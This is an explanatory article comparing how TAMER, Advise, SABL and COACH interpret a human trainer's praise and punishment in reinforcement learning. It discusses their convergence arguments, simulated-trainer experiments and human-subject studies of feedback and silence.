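# W. Bradley Knox's TAMER and the debate over what human feedback means

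## Four readings of a trainer's "good" and "bad"

Evaluative feedback is a signal of approval or disapproval that a person (the trainer) gives while watching a computer program (the agent) act. The agent may control a game character or a robot. Someone who can neither program the agent nor perform the task can often still tell whether the agent is doing it well, and so can train it. In 2008, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), one of the earliest general methods for learning from such feedback.

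In one set of experiments in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) had people train a simulated robot to cross a grid of 30 cells and find water. The robot moved about every 0.8 seconds. Trainers had one key for reward and one for punishment, which the program recorded as +1 and −1. Nobody told them these numbers or when to press the keys. Suppose the robot turns a corner and the trainer presses the reward key. The turn may have been the best move available, only a decent one, or better than the robot's usual move there. The robot receives the same +1 in every case, and it needs a rule for turning that number into a change of behaviour.

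### Why praise is not ordinary reward

The proposed rules all borrow their terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. A state is the situation the agent is in, such as the robot's cell, and an action is one of the moves open to it there. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, often by giving each action a probability, and the target policy is the one the trainer wants the agent to learn. Reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and the agent tries to maximise its long-run sum. The discount factor, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much future rewards count. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value, and at 0 only the next reward counts.

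The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected discounted sum of reward from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. The state's value, V(s), is the average of Q over all the actions in that state, weighted by how often the policy picks each one. The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than the learner's current average behaviour in that state. Q* is the action value when the agent follows the best possible policy.

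The simplest rule is to treat each key press as reward and have a standard algorithm maximise the sum, but this can lead the robot to circle forever instead of reaching its goal. Suppose it walks round a loop of four cells, and the trainer praises three of the steps and punishes one. Each lap brings in +2, or an average of 0.5 a step, so with a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth about 50. A direct walk to the water that earns praise at each of ten steps is worth less than 10, because the episode and the praise end at the goal.

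Knox and Stone named this the positive circuits problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012). A positive circuit is a loop of behaviour that an agent repeats forever because it earns more praise than finishing the task. With a discount factor of 1, the loop's value is infinite, so no finite bonus at the goal can outweigh it. Such loops are likely because trainers tend to praise more than they punish. A lower discount factor makes the loop less attractive. At 0.75, the loop in the example is worth less than 3 and the ten-step walk nearly 4. Earlier projects had mostly used factors between 0.7 and 0.9, which are low for the field, and Knox and Stone observed that nobody had pointed out the pattern.

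### TAMER: a judgement with the future already counted

TAMER takes the discount factor all the way to 0. The agent learns a function H(s,a), a prediction of the feedback the trainer will give for action a in state s, and then takes the action with the highest prediction. This way of choosing is called myopic. In the algorithm that Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, set out, the agent begins each step by reading the feedback that has arrived since the last one. If there is any, it compares the number with its prediction and adjusts the weights of its model. For a simple linear model the rule is:

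change in a weight = step size × (actual feedback − predicted feedback) × the feature that the weight multiplies

This is supervised learning, the fitting of a model to labelled examples, and it needs none of the methods that reinforcement learning uses to estimate distant consequences. With a step size of 0.2 and one weight for each pair of state and action, a first +1 of praise raises the prediction from 0 to 0.2, and a second raises it to 0.36. Because each update closes part of the gap between the prediction and the feedback, praise can also lower a prediction. If bursts of rapid pressing have raised it to 3, a single +1 brings it down to 2.6.

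When no feedback arrives, the 2009 algorithm skips the update, since the trainer may have looked away or may have stopped giving feedback because the agent already behaves well. But in Knox and Stone's 2014 grid experiments, the model updated at every step, so silence counted as feedback of 0.

Knox and Stone argue that an agent can always take the action with the highest prediction and still explore, because the trainer drives the exploration. A good trainer, they say, punishes an unwanted action until its prediction falls below that of another action, which the agent then tries. This fails when the trainer does not know of an action or cannot judge it.

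They defend the discount factor of 0 on the grounds that the trainer's signal already includes foresight. A reinforcement learner whose only reward comes at the end of a game has to work out which earlier moves deserve the credit. An attentive trainer has done that work before pressing the key. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, give the example of a checkers move that loses no piece but leads to a bad position later. A trainer who sees this coming punishes the move at once, so adding up future feedback as well would be superfluous. The argument depends on how well the trainer foresees consequences, and Knox and Stone acknowledge that the method has a drawback. A myopic model can store a policy but not the goal behind it, so the trainer has to micromanage.

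There has been some confusion about what kind of quantity H is. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), which introduced COACH, argues that the feedback can be read as samples of Q* because a TAMER agent maximises only the next signal. Two later robotics papers, *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) and *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), also equate the feedback with Q*. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021), a survey co-written by Stone, says the feedback roughly corresponds to the action value of the policy the trainer has in mind. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead classifies TAMER among methods that replace reward.

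The 2009 papers commit themselves to less. Knox and Stone call the feedback a direct label on recent behaviour and write that H is not an exact replacement for a reward function. Knox and colleagues suppose that feedback lies closer to long-term value than to immediate goodness, but a footnote disclaims any numerical discounted sum in the trainer's head. (The 2014 article does call the learned model "also an action-value function", but only because value and next signal coincide when the discount factor is 0.)

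The distinction matters in practice, for example in a position where every move loses. Q* uses one scale across the whole task, so it is low for all of those moves, but a trainer may still praise the least bad one. TAMER can still learn from this feedback because it only compares actions within one state, so H only has to rank them as the trainer would.

### Policy Shaping and SABL: evidence about the correct action

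In 2013 Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, gave up the idea that feedback measures anything. They read "right" and "wrong" as labels on whether an action is optimal, and they assume that the trainer knows the answer but that noise sometimes flips the label on its way to the agent. The consistency C is the probability that a label agrees with the optimal policy. Their algorithm, Advise, counts the "right" labels for an action in a state, subtracts the "wrong" ones to get a difference D, and computes:

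probability that the action is optimal = C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. If the action is optimal, each "right" has probability C and each "wrong" has probability 1 − C; if it is not, the probabilities are swapped. Opposite labels cancel, so only the difference matters, and five "right" and three "wrong" count the same as two "right". With C = 0.8 and D = 2, the probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. For a trainer barely better than chance, with C = 0.55, the same two labels yield only 0.60, and at C = 0.5 they carry no information.

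Griffith and colleagues then assume that each state has just one optimal action, so a label on one action also changes the probability that each of the others is optimal. With three actions and C = 0.8, two "right" labels for the first action and no other feedback give it a 0.89 probability of being optimal. A single "wrong" label for the second action raises the first action's probability to 0.93. Their agent also learns from the task's built-in reward, and it multiplies the probabilities from feedback by those from its own experience before choosing an action.

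Advise's formula does not use feedback as reward, since it never adds feedback into a sum to maximise. Griffith and colleagues also explicitly reject that reading, though Zhang and colleagues list Advise among the methods that adopt it.

Advise draws no conclusion from silence, but silence can be informative. If a dog trainer gives treats and almost never scolds, a withheld treat suggests that the dog did something wrong. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) accounted for this in SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), an algorithm presented in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*. In their model, the trainer first judges whether the action matches the target policy, with a small probability of error, and then decides whether to respond. The parameter μ+ is the probability of silence after an action the trainer judges correct, and μ− is the probability of silence after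 one the trainer judges incorrect. Together, they describe the training strategy, which is the trainer's habit of when to praise, punish or stay silent.

For a trainer who errs 5% of the time and punishes rarely (μ+ = 0.1, μ− = 0.9), the model gives these probabilities:

| Trainer's response | After a correct action | After a wrong action | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.855 | 0.045 | 19 to 1 for correct |
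| Punishment | 0.005 | 0.095 | 19 to 1 for wrong |
| Silence | 0.14 | 0.86 | about 6 to 1 for wrong |

SABL keeps a probability for each action being the correct one, multiplies it by the matching entry after every step, and rescales the probabilities to total 1. An agent with four possible moves might start with 0.25 on each. If it tries one and the trainer doesn't press a key, the probability of that move drops to 0.05 and the other three rise to 0.32 each.

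When μ+ equals μ−, silence is equally likely after correct and wrong actions, so the agent learns nothing from it. SABL then treats labels exactly as the single-optimum version of Advise does, with one minus the error rate in place of C. But an agent that assumes the wrong strategy can misread silence. If it mistakes a trainer who only rewards for one who only punishes, it will count every silence as approval. Loftin and colleagues therefore added a variant, I-SABL, that estimates μ+ and μ− during training. Where explicit feedback has already shown which action is correct, the agent can check how often the trainer stayed silent after correct and wrong actions.

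Both methods ignore the strength of feedback, whereas TAMER takes more praise to mean a better action. In SABL, one action can be more likely than another to be the correct one, but it can't be more correct. Loftin and colleagues also doubt that the strength of feedback reflects the quality of an action, since a trainer who presses a key many times in a row may only be frustrated.

### COACH: a comparison with what the learner usually does

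COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) starts from a family of algorithms with two parts. The actor is a policy with adjustable parameters. The critic estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected, and this estimate of the advantage drives the changes to the actor. MacGlashan and colleagues remove the critic and put the trainer's feedback in its place:

change in parameters = learning rate × (gradient of the action's probability ÷ the action's probability) × feedback

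The gradient is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely. Positive feedback moves them that way, negative feedback moves them the opposite way, and no feedback leaves them unchanged. The division gives each piece of feedback on a rare action more weight, to make up for how seldom the agent takes it. Unlike in TAMER, the size of earlier praise doesn't affect the update, so a weak +1 after much stronger praise still raises the action's probability.

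If feedback is an advantage, it should fade as the agent learns. Once the agent takes an action nearly every time, that action is its average behaviour and the advantage approaches zero, so a trainer's silence means that the agent is doing nothing new. MacGlashan and colleagues connect this with habits that animal trainers cultivate: tapering praise, scaling it to the size of the improvement, and praising a mediocre action while it is progress but punishing it later. They call this last habit "policy shaping", but it is unrelated to Griffith and colleagues' method of the same name; "rewarding improvement" is less confusing. To give exact advantages, a trainer would have to know the agent's policy, but in practice people estimate it by watching. MacGlashan and colleagues also argue that learning from such feedback converges.

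### One action under the four readings

The disagreement is clearest for a single action. MacGlashan and colleagues make the argument in symbols, but it is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose an agent in some state has three actions, with values 2, 5 and 8. These values stay fixed because the agent already behaves perfectly everywhere else. It now tries the action with value 5, and the question is what the trainer will signal.

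| Reading | If the agent usually takes the worst action | If the agent usually takes the best action |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | a score between those of the other two actions | the same score |
| Policy Shaping | "wrong" | "wrong" |
| SABL | "wrong", or silence from a trainer who seldom punishes | the same |
| COACH | praise, 5 − 2 = +3 | criticism, 5 − 8 = −3 |

An agent that picks among the three actions at random averages 5, so under COACH's reading the middle action should draw no response. In the conference version of their paper, MacGlashan and colleagues call feedback policy-dependent if the feedback for the same action changes with how the learner has been behaving. They class TAMER, Policy Shaping and SABL as methods that assume feedback does not change in this way.

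Misreading the feedback has calculable consequences. Suppose the trainer rewards improvement and praises the middle action. After one press, Advise with C = 0.8 assigns this action a 0.8 probability of being optimal. When the trainer later criticizes it, the first "wrong" only brings the probability back to 0.5.

The table simplifies TAMER's position, because Knox and Stone anticipated this difficulty. The 2009 TAMER paper conjectures that the trainer's feedback function changes because people raise their standards as the agent improves. Knox and colleagues describe teaching a dog to jump and touch a circle on a wall. At first the owner rewards the dog for approaching the wall, then only for touching it, then only for touching it higher up. They suggest that people reward improvement, so they don't keep praising a high school senior for long division. Knox and colleagues had not tested this,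 but they drew from it the design rule that the learner should weight recent feedback more heavily, as TAMER's small incremental updates do.

MacGlashan and colleagues write that TAMER does not support trainers who reward improvement or who taper their praise. The claim looks too strong for trainers who reward improvement. Suppose the step size is 0.2, one punishment has put the worst action at −0.2, and the best action, still untried, is at 0. Three presses of praise raise the middle action to 0.49. Once the trainer's standards rise, two presses of punishment lower it to −0.05, and the agent moves on to the best action. Tapering is a more serious problem for TAMER, depending on how the trainer does it. The 2009 rule skips silent steps, so praise that fades into silence does no harm, but praise that gets weaker lowers the prediction, and the agent may abandon an action that the trainer is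 still praising.

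## What proofs and simulated trainers show

### Why COACH can do without a critic

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that COACH converges because it follows the policy gradient, the direction of change in a policy's parameters that raises expected discounted reward fastest. Richard Sutton and colleagues showed in 1999 how an agent can follow this gradient from experience. After each action, the agent makes the same update as COACH, using a signal whose average is the action value Q under its current policy. The signal may also be Q minus any amount that depends only on the state.

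The subtraction does no harm because the probabilities of the actions in a state add up to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. Take an agent that picks equally among three actions worth 2, 5 and 8. If it moves one percentage point of probability from the worst action to the best, its average rises by 0.01 × 8 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.06. If 5 is subtracted from every value, the gain is 0.01 × 3 − 0.01 × (−3), which is also 0.06. The state's value V(s) is likewise the same for every action in the state, so the advantage can serve as the signal, and a trainer who supplies it makes the critic unnecessary.

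The guarantee covers only a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. It also holds only for a trainer who can, in MacGlashan and colleagues' words, "peer inside" the learner and see its current policy. The proof would work equally well if feedback equaled Q under the current policy instead of the advantage, though that feedback would not fade as the agent improves.

Griffith and colleagues make a looser argument of the same kind for Advise. If the agent keeps receiving labels and their consistency is not 0.5, it should eventually have enough information to identify the optimal action. Each argument has its own interpretation of feedback as a premise.

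### Advise with a programmed trainer

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on two small games. Their Pac-Man had a 5-by-5 grid with two food pellets and one ghost, and their Frogger had a 4-by-4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. The agent gained 500 points for winning, and lost 500 for losing and 1 for each time step. Instead of a trainer, they used an oracle, a program that looked up the best action in a hand-labelled list. Its two settings were the likelihood L that it gave feedback after an action and the consistency C. When several actions tied for best, the experimenters took 10 points off all but one to satisfy Advise's assumption that only one action is optimal.

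Every agent learned from the game's score through Bayesian Q-learning, and the baseline agent used only the score. Advise was compared with three other ways of using feedback: action biasing and control sharing, both from Knox and Stone's work on combining feedback with reward, and reward shaping. Action biasing adds a weighted record of past feedback to each action's estimated value when the agent chooses. With control sharing, the agent sometimes chooses its action from the feedback record alone. Reward shaping adds the feedback to the score. The results below are cumulative rewards averaged over 500 runs of 300 episodes. They are on a scale set by the maximum possible reward, where 0 means no better than the baseline.

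| Feedback | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Every step, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| One step in ten, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
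| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Half the steps, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The published version of this table puts two pairs of L and C values under the wrong headings. It lists L = 0.1 and C = 1.0 under "Reduced Consistency", and L = 1.0 and C = 0.55 under "Reduced Frequency". The paper attributes the rivals' worst failures, such as the −2.87, to reduced consistency, so the headings match the results and the L and C values are switched. The table above corrects the error.

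Advise beat all three rivals in six of the eight tests, but Griffith and colleagues gave it the feedback's true consistency each time, while they tuned the rivals for perfect feedback and kept those settings throughout. The settings strongly affected the rivals' performance. In Pac-Man, action biasing with each label worth 1,000 points beat the baseline when 80% of labels were correct but fell far below it when 55% were. In Frogger, the reward-shaping agent could get stuck in endless loops if a label counted for more than 1 point.

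Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with incorrect values for the consistency of feedback. When the true value was 0.8, an agent set to 0.55 did little better than the baseline because it made almost no use of the labels. An agent set to 1.0 learned faster than one set to the true value, though they warn that overconfidence can lead to a worse policy when feedback is rare. In a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 labelled states, Advise kept its lead over the baseline, while the rival methods lost nearly all of their advantage. The rivals' settings for how quickly feedback loses influence suited the smaller game, and nobody had retuned them.

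Later work removed the need to know C in advance. *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019) calls this need a major limitation of Advise and estimates each trainer's consistency during learning, first for each state-action pair and then as an average. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021), estimates for several simulated trainers in 5-by-5 Pac-Man converged towards the true values. An agent that knows a trainer is always wrong can reverse every label, so that trainer is as useful as one who is always right.

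None of these experiments tested TAMER itself, which learns from the trainer alone. Action biasing and control sharing combine feedback with a score. The results support treating labels as evidence when an agent has both feedback and a score, but they don't show how Advise and TAMER would compare with feedback alone.

### The reviewers' objections

NeurIPS accepted the paper and posted the anonymous reviews and the authors' reply. One reviewer disputed the central claim that Advise does not convert feedback into values. The reviewer wrote that the method does exactly that when it subtracts the number of "wrong" labels from the number of "right" ones. Griffith and colleagues answered that Advise uses this difference, D, only to estimate how likely an action is to be the correct one. Advise never treats D as a utility or combines it with the action values that the agent learns from the score.

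The reply is right about the danger that matters most in practice. Advise never adds D up over future steps, so an agent cannot build up a total by circling. TAMER doesn't add up its predictions either, and it too keeps one number for each action in a state, but that number settles at the usual strength of the feedback. With a step size of 0.2, ten presses of +1 bring it to 0.89, and further presses can only take it closer to 1. D, by contrast, keeps growing with the amount of evidence. Ten "right" labels bring it to 10, and with C = 0.8 the agent is then practically certain that the action is optimal.

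Another reviewer asked how Advise would cope with trainers who reward improvement, such as a psychologist who teaches a rat to pull a chain by first rewarding it for coming near. Such a trainer's "errors" follow a pattern. Griffith and colleagues replied that early feedback would steer exploration towards the right region and that, once the feedback subsided, the agent would rely on what it had learned from the score. That works in Pac-Man, which has a score, but not for an agent that learns only from its trainer. The experiments with the oracle did not test how Advise handles patterned errors, because the oracle's errors were random.

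### Three algorithms and three kinds of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues varied the feedback as well as the algorithm. Their agent starts in a corner of an 8-by-5 grid and has to reach a goal seven cells along the same row. Reaching it earns 5 points, and each of the six cells in between costs 1, so the best route goes up a row, across and back down, in nine steps. They trained Q-learning (a standard algorithm that estimates action values from reward), a simplified TAMER and COACH with three kinds of simulated feedback:

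- the task's own reward;
- action labels, with +1 for each optimal action, −1 for entering a cell to avoid and +5 at the goal;
- the advantage, which the program worked out from the task's reward and the learner's actual policy.

MacGlashan and colleagues ran each of the nine combinations 99 times, stopped any episode at 1,000 steps, and compared the median number of steps to the goal. With the task's reward, Q-learning did best. TAMER could fail to learn, and COACH did poorly because each signal affected only the latest action, so the 5 points for reaching the goal did not reinforce earlier moves. In a follow-up, they gave COACH an eligibility trace, a fading record of past actions that allows a signal to affect earlier choices as well. COACH then learned reasonable behaviour, though more slowly than Q-learning.

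With action labels, TAMER did slightly better than COACH, and Q-learning got stuck in a positive circuit, repeatedly stepping off the best route and back on. This loop earns +1 every second step, which is worth about 50 in the long run, while walking to the goal earns at most 14. COACH avoided the loop because, without an eligibility trace, it shifts probability towards whichever action gets the best feedback in each state, and a fixed label works almost as well as an advantage for that.

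With advantage feedback, COACH did best. Q-learning performed poorly for most of the training, and 14% of its runs still did badly after 100 episodes. TAMER started very badly. Its median run caught up with COACH after about ten episodes, but 29% of its runs hit the 1,000-step limit in all 100 episodes.

The 29% figure may not apply to TAMER as Knox and Stone designed it. MacGlashan and colleagues print a rule for TAMER that adds 0.2 times the feedback to the stored number, whereas Knox and Stone's 2009 rule corrects a prediction error. With labels of +1 and −1, the printed rule keeps a count of praise minus punishment. This is Advise's D on another scale, so the rule ranks the actions in a state in the same order as Advise.

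This changes how the agent responds when a trainer raises the standard. Under the printed rule, three presses of praise raise a mediocre action to 0.6, and the trainer then needs four punishments to push it below an untried action at 0. Under the 2009 rule, two are enough. The weakening praise of advantage feedback can mislead an agent using the 2009 rule, but not one using the printed rule. If the experiment used the printed rule, the original TAMER might have done better or worse than the version tested.

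### Discounting and E-COACH

COACH's convergence argument also has a gap, which Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, traced to discounting. COACH's objective gives less weight to later steps, but the algorithm weights an update at step 10 the same as one at the start. Shah and colleagues conclude that it behaves as if the discount factor were 1 and can therefore settle on a poor policy when the feedback is the task's reward.

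They illustrate this with a single choice. Going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 at once and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor γ, left is worth 4 + 10γ, so left is better only when γ is above 0.6. At 0.5, right is better, 10 to 9. An agent that ignores discounting compares 14 with 10 and goes left.

A fading trace can hide the flaw. If credit halves with each step back, COACH values the left path at 9 and chooses correctly. Shah and colleagues reply that a fading trace can't replace discounting in general, because discounting also determines how much weight the objective gives to states the agent reaches early.

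Their variant, E-COACH (episodic COACH), multiplies the signal at step t by γ^t and keeps every action of the episode in the trace at full strength. They prove that it converges, in the sense of policy gradient methods, under three types of feedback. When the feedback is the task's reward, its average update equals that of REINFORCE, a standard policy gradient algorithm. When the feedback is the advantage, the signals for later actions average to zero, because the advantages in any state add up to zero when weighted by how often the policy picks each action. Only the signal for the action itself remains, as in the original argument. The third type gives 1 for the trainer's intended action and 0 for any other, so the target policy collects 1 at every step, the most any policy can collect.

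This last proof adds up the 1s forever, so it assumes that the task never ends. In the 8-by-5 grid, feedback stops at the goal, so an E-COACH agent with a discount factor of 0.99 could earn about 50 by stepping back and forth but less than 9 by finishing. The same assumption weakens Shah and colleagues' claim that the original COACH ends up with a poor policy under right/wrong feedback for the same reason as under reward. In a task that never ends, the target policy earns the most at every step whatever the discount factor, so the example with left and right does not apply.

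Shah and colleagues also ran E-COACH, Q-learning and TAMER on a 10-by-10 grid, ten times each for 150 episodes. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three types of feedback. TAMER did badly with the task's reward, as expected from its design, and had difficulty with advantages. They argue that TAMER should in principle cope with advantages, because the action with the highest value under the current policy also has the highest advantage, and a model that keeps up with the changing feedback would find it. They note that MacGlashan and colleagues had seen TAMER do well with advantages, which fits the median run in that experiment but overlooks the 29%.

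The TAMER in this second comparison does correct prediction errors, so the additive rule can't fully explain why it does poorly with advantages. But the comparison had only ten runs, and Q-learning succeeded here after failing in the smaller grid, which suggests that the set-up matters as much as the algorithm.

### What the guarantees leave open

The August 2026 survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* classifies TAMER as a replacement for reward, and Policy Shaping and COACH as guidance that acts on the policy or its gradient without changing the reward. The survey defines these classes for its own review and cautions that they are not standard terms. Of the three methods, only COACH has a formal result, which shows local convergence.

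COACH's better entry is little evidence of which reading is correct, since the proof assumes that trainers give the kind of feedback COACH needs. The simulations have the same limitation. Griffith and colleagues derived Advise from a model in which trainers make independent random errors, and their simulated trainer made errors of that kind. In the 8-by-5 grid, each algorithm came first with the feedback it was built for, and the program that supplied advantages had access to the learner's internal state, which no person has. Experiments of this kind show which algorithm suits which feedback, but the experimenter decides what the simulated trainer's feedback means. Zhang and colleagues point out that the nature of feedback may vary with the task and the trainer, and only experiments with people can show which kinds they give.

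## Experiments on how people give feedback

### The same step after bad, middling and good behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge the same action differently depending on how the learner has been behaving. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow cell on a grid as fast as possible without stepping on green cells. After every step, the trainer set a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels ran from a mild electric shock and scolding, through "do nothing" at zero, to praise and treats.

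The dog followed a script and did not learn. In the first two episodes, one group of trainers saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green cells, another saw an "alright" dog that detoured around them, and a third saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third episode, all three groups saw the dog take the detour, which begins with a step to the left. The table shows their feedback on that step.

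| First two episodes | Mean | Median | What an advantage would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | about zero |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | negative |

The group that had seen the bad dog gave clearly different feedback from both other groups (p < 0.01 for each comparison). The three groups would have agreed if an action always earned the same feedback, so the experiment refutes that assumption.

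MacGlashan and colleagues also conclude that the sign of the feedback changes, but the evidence is weaker. The positive result is significant only in a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09. The trainers in that group also disagreed. Half gave 24 or more, and the mean was 9.8, so the other half must have averaged less than zero. The paper doesn't report group sizes, but the means, spreads and test statistics suggest roughly 15 to 20 people in each group.

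The results don't fit the advantage reading well either. The "alright" dog's step to the left matched its earlier behavior, so its advantage was about zero, but trainers punished it. The good dog's decline should have drawn the harshest response, but the mean response was milder than for the "alright" dog, and the two groups did not differ significantly. The advantage reading therefore predicts the right sign in two of the three groups, as does the view that a detour is wrong whatever came before it.

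The advantage reading could still hold if trainers compare an action with what they expect by now. Someone who has scolded a dog twice for the same detour may expect it to have stopped, so a third detour is disappointing. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure expectations.

Simple contrast would explain the praise just as well. A mediocre step may look good to anyone who has just watched a dog walk through forbidden cells, whether or not they are thinking about that dog's policy. Like the advantage reading, contrast wrongly predicts the harshest feedback after good behaviour. Replacing the dog before the last episode would help separate the two explanations, since contrast should carry over to a new dog and a judgement of the old dog's progress should not. The experimenters also told trainers in advance that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" and showed them examples,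 so the label alone may have lowered or raised trainers' standards.

### Teaching and critiquing

An earlier experiment might seem to conflict with this one. In *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues had students give feedback to TAMER agents that were learning to play Tetris. The agent chose where to put each falling piece, and the trainer used two keys to score the placement from −4 to 4. The researchers told 27 students that the agent was learning from them and another 30 that they were critiquing a recording.

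Over 720 placements, the two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents learned to play about equally well. On both measures, the data favoured "no difference" by more than four to one. Knox and colleagues had half expected trainers who knew they were teaching to make less effort once the agent was doing reasonably well.

The two experiments don't conflict, because MacGlashan and colleagues varied the behaviour that trainers saw, while Knox and colleagues varied what trainers believed about their own role. Someone who thinks they are watching a recording can still be more generous to a player who is improving. Knox and colleagues also measured how often people gave feedback, but did not test whether the same placement could earn praise in one situation and punishment in another.

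Loftin and colleagues also cite this work as showing that a learner's mistakes can lead trainers to give feedback more often, but the evidence for this is thin. In a second Tetris experiment with 79 students, some agents always chose the placement with the highest predicted feedback, while others sometimes deliberately chose a worse one. One group of agents did this more when their own trainer gave feedback less often, and another group did it based on a different trainer's feedback record.

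Across all the students, the rate of feedback did not differ significantly between groups, and the agents that never misbehaved learned to play better. A difference in feedback appeared only after Knox and colleagues excluded trainers whose agents had not consistently cleared more than ten lines a game, leaving groups of 16, 10 and 10. Even then, the difference was only marginal (p < 0.1). Misbehaviour may have affected which agents passed the ten-line test, so the remaining groups are hard to compare. Knox and colleagues' claim to have established "the first causal connection between misbehavior and teacher attention" is therefore too strong.

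Later studies better support the general idea that people respond to a learner's performance. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) reports that people teach differently depending on whether a robot makes errors. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, found that people decide whether to instruct a robot or evaluate it based on its recent performance and overall progress. But a change in teaching method doesn't show what a person means by a particular "good".

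The Tetris experiments also showed that instructions can affect how much feedback people give. In the first, Knox and colleagues asked students to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move. In the second, they asked students to press a key if they felt it was necessary to reward or punish the agent, and students gave less feedback. An agent that infers something from a lack of feedback would have to account for such differences.

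### What trainers mean by silence

Loftin and colleagues measured how often people gave no feedback after correct and wrong actions. Participants trained a virtual dog to chase away rats that appeared every two seconds from one of 12 points around the screen. The dog had to run towards the edge the rat was coming from, so there was always one correct action.

The researchers sorted training sessions by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions and to more than half of the wrong ones. Balanced trainers usually responded to both. Reward-focused trainers usually praised correct actions and ignored wrong ones, punishment-focused trainers usually punished wrong actions and ignored correct ones, and inactive trainers usually ignored both. In some of the Mechanical Turk sessions, a robot, a snake or an arrow replaced the dog.

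| Trainers and agent | Balanced | Reward-focused | Punishment-focused | Inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, dog | 93 | 125 | 6 | 3 |
| Mechanical Turk, dog | 151 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Mechanical Turk, robot | 188 | 21 | 0 | 4 |
| Mechanical Turk, snake | 64 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Mechanical Turk, arrow | 43 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

More than half of the volunteer sessions were reward-focused, compared with about one in nine on Mechanical Turk. The most likely reason is the volunteers' experience with training dogs. Loftin and colleagues recruited them from a game design class, a computer science mailing list and two online dog training communities, one of them devoted to positive reinforcement. In the first volunteer study, people with more experience training dogs were significantly more likely to focus on reward. All but four participants in the second study had such experience, and about three-quarters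 of its sessions began reward-focused, up from 44% in the first.

Money may also have affected the results, because Mechanical Turk workers earned a bonus if the agent reached 90% accuracy and so had a reason to provide as much information as possible. However, tripling the bonus barely changed the share of balanced sessions (88% instead of 85%). Loftin and colleagues also left out Mechanical Turk sessions in which the agent failed to reach 50% accuracy, which may have removed some inactive trainers.

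The agent's appearance made no significant difference. When the dog cried out after punishment, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 10% to 14% without the cry. That fits the idea that people feel sorry for the dog, but this difference was not significant either.

To work out which kind of trainer it has, an I-SABL agent starts with a random guess at the target policy and then alternates between two calculations:

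1. It takes the current guess as correct and works out how well each possible pair of silence rates, μ+ after correct actions and μ− after wrong ones, would explain the feedback so far. From this it calculates how much a silence should count for or against an action.
2. For each situation, it scores every action by adding up its praise, punishment and silence with these weights. The highest-scoring actions become the new guess.

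The algorithm repeats this until its guess stops changing. Before there is any feedback, all pairs of silence rates are equally likely, so silence has no weight. Suppose the history then strongly indicates a trainer who errs 5% of the time, with μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9. If a punishment counts as −1 for an action, each silence now counts as about −0.6. If the dog meets a rat at a new point and runs left twice without a response, left scores about −1.2. The untried directions score 0, so the dog tries one of them next.

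The method assumes that each trainer keeps one strategy throughout. Loftin and colleagues checked this by comparing the two halves of each session, and in the first study trainers kept the same strategy in 85% of sessions. The most common change, in 7% of sessions, was from a reward-focused strategy to a balanced one. The researchers suggest that these trainers began to punish mistakes once the dog was mostly right.

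The same comparison also bears on COACH, which treats feedback as an advantage. If that were right, trainers would praise less as the dog learned but still punish mistakes, so sessions would tend to end punishment-focused. Of the 216 volunteer sessions that began balanced or reward-focused, only three ended punishment-focused. The test is crude, because a trainer could praise much less over time and still respond to more than half of the correct actions, and some dogs never fully learned the task. But it gives no sign that trainers usually phase out praise entirely within a session.

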